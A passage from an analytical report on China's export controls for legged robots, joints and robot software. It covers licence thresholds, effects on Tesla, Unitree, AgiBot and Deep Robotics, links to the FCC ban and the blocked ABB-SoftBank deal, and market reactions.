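Some reports overstated the effect on parts. *Legged Robot Exports Restricted by China in New Controls* (Mills, 2026) listed dexterous hands as controlled hardware, but the notice lists only the technology for them. Mills also suggested that the rule made supply uncertain for Tesla's Optimus. Optimus has two legs, so a Chinese supplier can sell Tesla a joint designed for Optimus without a licence, however strong the joint is.

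The strongest rotary joint that Tesla showed for Optimus in 2022 would also have been below both limits. It produced 180 N·m and weighed 2.26 kg, or about 80 N·m per kilogram. Newer versions may be stronger. A supplier that sells the same joint to makers of humanoids and robot dogs would have more trouble, because it would have to show which machine it designed the joint for.

American buyers of large robot dogs face a new step, but there are few such buyers. Unitree earned 13.30% of its revenue in the United States in 2025, and Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs will bring in about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026. If Americans buy the same mix of products as everyone else, Unitree's 2025 American sales of dogs that need a licence would have been roughly 22 million yuan ($3.3 million). The FCC's import ban already keeps out newer models.

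Owners may notice the rule when a robot needs a new part. Unitree lists a peak torque of 360 N·m for the B2's joints, so a spare joint needs a licence if it weighs less than 3.6 kg. The ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application, and China's Spring Festival holiday falls in early February. If it accepts an application on 29 December, the exporter could wait into March 2027. A power company with several robot dogs could use another in the meantime, but one with a single robot would have to go back to inspecting by hand. Software updates might also need licences if officials treat each one as an export.

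The software and know-how rules could reach further than the hardware rule, because Chinese companies do more than ship robots. According to Yi, Unitree, AgiBot and LimX Dynamics have begun offering foreign customers open development platforms, software licences and joint research. An American start-up that trains a humanoid in a Chinese simulator could lose updates to the simulator, but would have alternatives. Associated Press described the United States as ahead in many areas of the AI that controls robots, and Chinese developers rely on Nvidia's software. Losing Chinese code would therefore delay most American developers much less than losing Chinese actuators.

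### Why analysts still see a warning

Modern Robotics & A.I. argued that the controls on components and software could matter far more to foreign robot makers than the limits on whole machines. This is doubtful for components under the current rule, but more plausible as a forecast, because Chinese officials now have a control code, numerical limits and a licensing procedure for robot joints. If they deleted the words that tie the joints to controlled robots, the strongest humanoid joints would need a licence too. If they also lowered the torque limits, the rule would cover many of the actuators that make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

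China has expanded controls in this way before. It added more drone parts to its list between 2023 and 2026, and in October 2025 it tried to add five more rare earths.

Officials will also learn about the trade from the customs declarations. Exporters must state the speed, range or torque of products that come close to a limit, so the ministry can see how many of these products go abroad before it decides whether to move the limit. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, and it occurs even if the ministry never refuses a licence.

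The rule does not require Tesla, Figure and smaller developers to replace their Chinese suppliers, but it gives them a reason to test a second source. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant quoted by Mills, thought that fewer cheap Chinese robots could leave an opening for American component makers. Testing a Japanese reducer now takes some engineering time. A developer that waited until China required licences for joints would have to do the same work while competing with other buyers for the same parts.

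### Why Beijing restricted its own robots

The commerce ministry gave military use as its reason. A spokesperson said the items can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The ministry also cited its non-proliferation duties and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements.

The hardware thresholds fit this reason fairly well. An army would want a robot that can carry a heavy load, work in a desert or an Arctic winter, communicate by satellite and walk 15 km. The rule also applies to every country, as a non-proliferation measure should. It leaves out most humanoids, which are the best-known Chinese robots but not the most useful to soldiers. Rui Ma, founder of the consultancy Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that China wanted to limit the transfer of sensitive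 dual-use technology to foreign militaries.

The same features are useful to fire brigades and oil refineries, so the thresholds cannot separate military buyers from civilian ones. Officials have to rely on what buyers declare, as they do with magnets. The military rationale also does not explain why the software and technology rules cover how a household humanoid talks to its owner when the robot itself is exempt.

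The evidence that the rule is a reply to the FCC's July import ban is thin, though Mills wrote that observers widely interpret it that way. China had already answered the ban on 5 August with measures that it openly described as countermeasures. The robot rule came four months after the ban, whereas China answered American chip controls within a day in December 2024. The ministry also told countries with which it holds export-control talks about the rule beforehand, and gave exporters 29 days' notice. American buyers can use that time to order robots and spare joints, which would weaken the rule as retaliation.

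The FCC's ban may still have made the decision easier, because Chinese makers already had less to lose in the American market. Beijing may also value the rule as something it could give up in negotiations. The rule takes effect twelve days before the truce with Washington expires, but it is not publicly known whether officials chose the date for that reason.

The aim of keeping know-how in China better explains the software and technology rules. *China Imposes Export Controls on Legged Robots and Robot AI Software* (Faisal, 2026) links them to two other Chinese decisions that autumn: a draft list of controlled technologies and the blocking of a foreign takeover.

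The commerce ministry's draft list covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. AsiaOne reported that 23 are AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Unlike the robot notice, the draft explicitly exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

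The draft makes it more likely that the robot rule is part of a wider policy on technology transfer, because officials were working on the draft before the rule appeared and the draft is unrelated to bomb disposal. Its scope could still narrow before it is final.

In October 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to pay $5.375 billion for the robot business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company and one of the world's main makers of factory robots. On 5 November 2026 ABB said that China had prohibited SoftBank from buying the Chinese part of the business, according to EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). The Financial Times reported the same day that Chinese authorities planned to block the whole sale. Five days later the companies were considering separating the Chinese operations so that the rest of the deal could go ahead,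 according to EconoTimes' *ABB and SoftBank Weigh China Carve-Out After Robotics Deal Ban* (2026). China is the business's largest national market, so without the Chinese operations SoftBank would have a much smaller company on which to build its robot business.

According to Faisal, the reported reason for the ban was concern about sensitive robotics data leaving the country. Factory robots record how Chinese plants weld, paint and assemble, which is useful for training AI to do the same work. But the buyer is Japanese, and China has been restricting trade with Japan since January over Taiwan. Beijing might have approved an American or German buyer with the same plans. Much of ABB's technology also came from Europe, so blocking the sale protects Chinese data and factories more than Chinese inventions. The ABB case is therefore weaker evidence for the know-how explanation than the text of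 the robot rule, which restricts exports of Chinese designs and training systems to all countries.

The notice's limits on robot dogs look like a real, if blunt, military control, while its limits on software look like industrial policy under the same legal heading. If so, Beijing might lift or loosen the hardware limits in a deal and keep the ones on know-how. China did the same with rare earths, suspending most of its October 2025 notices but keeping the older ban on exporting refining technology.

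### What Chinese robot makers could lose

Investors watched Unitree most closely. Its foreign sales rose from 87.64 million yuan in 2023 to 732 million yuan ($108 million) in 2025, when they made up 43.65% of revenue from its main business. Its shares closed 8.04% lower on 1 December, the first trading day after the announcement.

Part of that fall reflected a wider market decline unrelated to the rule. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on the Shanghai technology board where Unitree trades, dropped 3.54% that day, and more than 3,900 shares fell across the mainland market, according to 金融界's *A股收评* (2026). Unitree fell about 4.5 percentage points more than the index. UBTech, whose humanoids are outside the hardware rule, fell about 3.8%. 林 (2026) reported in *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？* that Unitree's share price had also doubled from its low before the announcement. Some investors may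 therefore have been looking for a reason to sell.

The share of sales at risk is much smaller than the headline figure. In 2025 Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids and 698 million from robot dogs. Most of the dogs went to entertainment, research and education, where customers buy smaller models. If industrial dogs are 10% of revenue and Unitree sells 43.65% of them abroad, the licence rule affects about 4.4% of its revenue. Its share price fell about 4.4% more than the market, which would match the loss of all those sales, but investors more likely expected it to lose few of them and feared a wider rule later. Unitree told the Chinese outlet 蓝鲸财经 (2026) that it was still assessing the effect and would make an announcement if it proved significant.

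Companies that specialise in industrial robot dogs have more to lose from the rule. Unitree shipped the most robot dogs in the first half of 2026 but ranked fourth in industrial uses, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. AgiBot's robot-dog business, 智元酷拓, ranked first. Nearly 70% of its shipments went to industrial customers, and 40% went abroad.

Deep Robotics, which ranked second, makes robot dogs for power-line inspection and firefighting. Its foreign sales were only 61 million yuan in 2025, or 18.12% of revenue, but had grown about 500% in a year. It sold 681 X-series dogs for an average of 287,500 yuan ($42,500) each, which brought in more than half of its revenue. A company at this stage is trying to win its first foreign contracts, and a power company comparing bids may prefer a supplier that can promise a delivery date.

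| Company | Share of 2025 revenue from abroad | Exposure to the hardware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 43.65% | Industrial dogs, about 10% of 2026 revenue including sales in China |
| UBTech | 23.75%, including Hong Kong | None directly, by its own account |
| Deep Robotics | 18.12% | High, because it mainly sells industrial dogs |
| AgiBot | Under 10%, nearly 20% in early 2026 | Mostly through its robot-dog business |

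Chinese makers would keep most of the world market even if some customers left. They shipped more than 90% of the nearly 35,000 robot dogs sold worldwide in the first half of 2026. About 14,000 of the total, or 40%, went to industrial users. Boston Dynamics in the United States and ANYbotics in Switzerland are the obvious alternatives for buyers who do not want to wait. But non-Chinese makers together shipped fewer than 3,500 dogs in those six months, so they could not quickly replace Chinese supply.

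The licence is free, but exporters have to spend staff time on it, keep money tied up in finished robots, and find out who will use each machine and for what. A large company can hire people for this, but a start-up that sells through distributors in several countries may not know its final customers. After 29 December, it will have to identify them before it can ship them a large robot dog.
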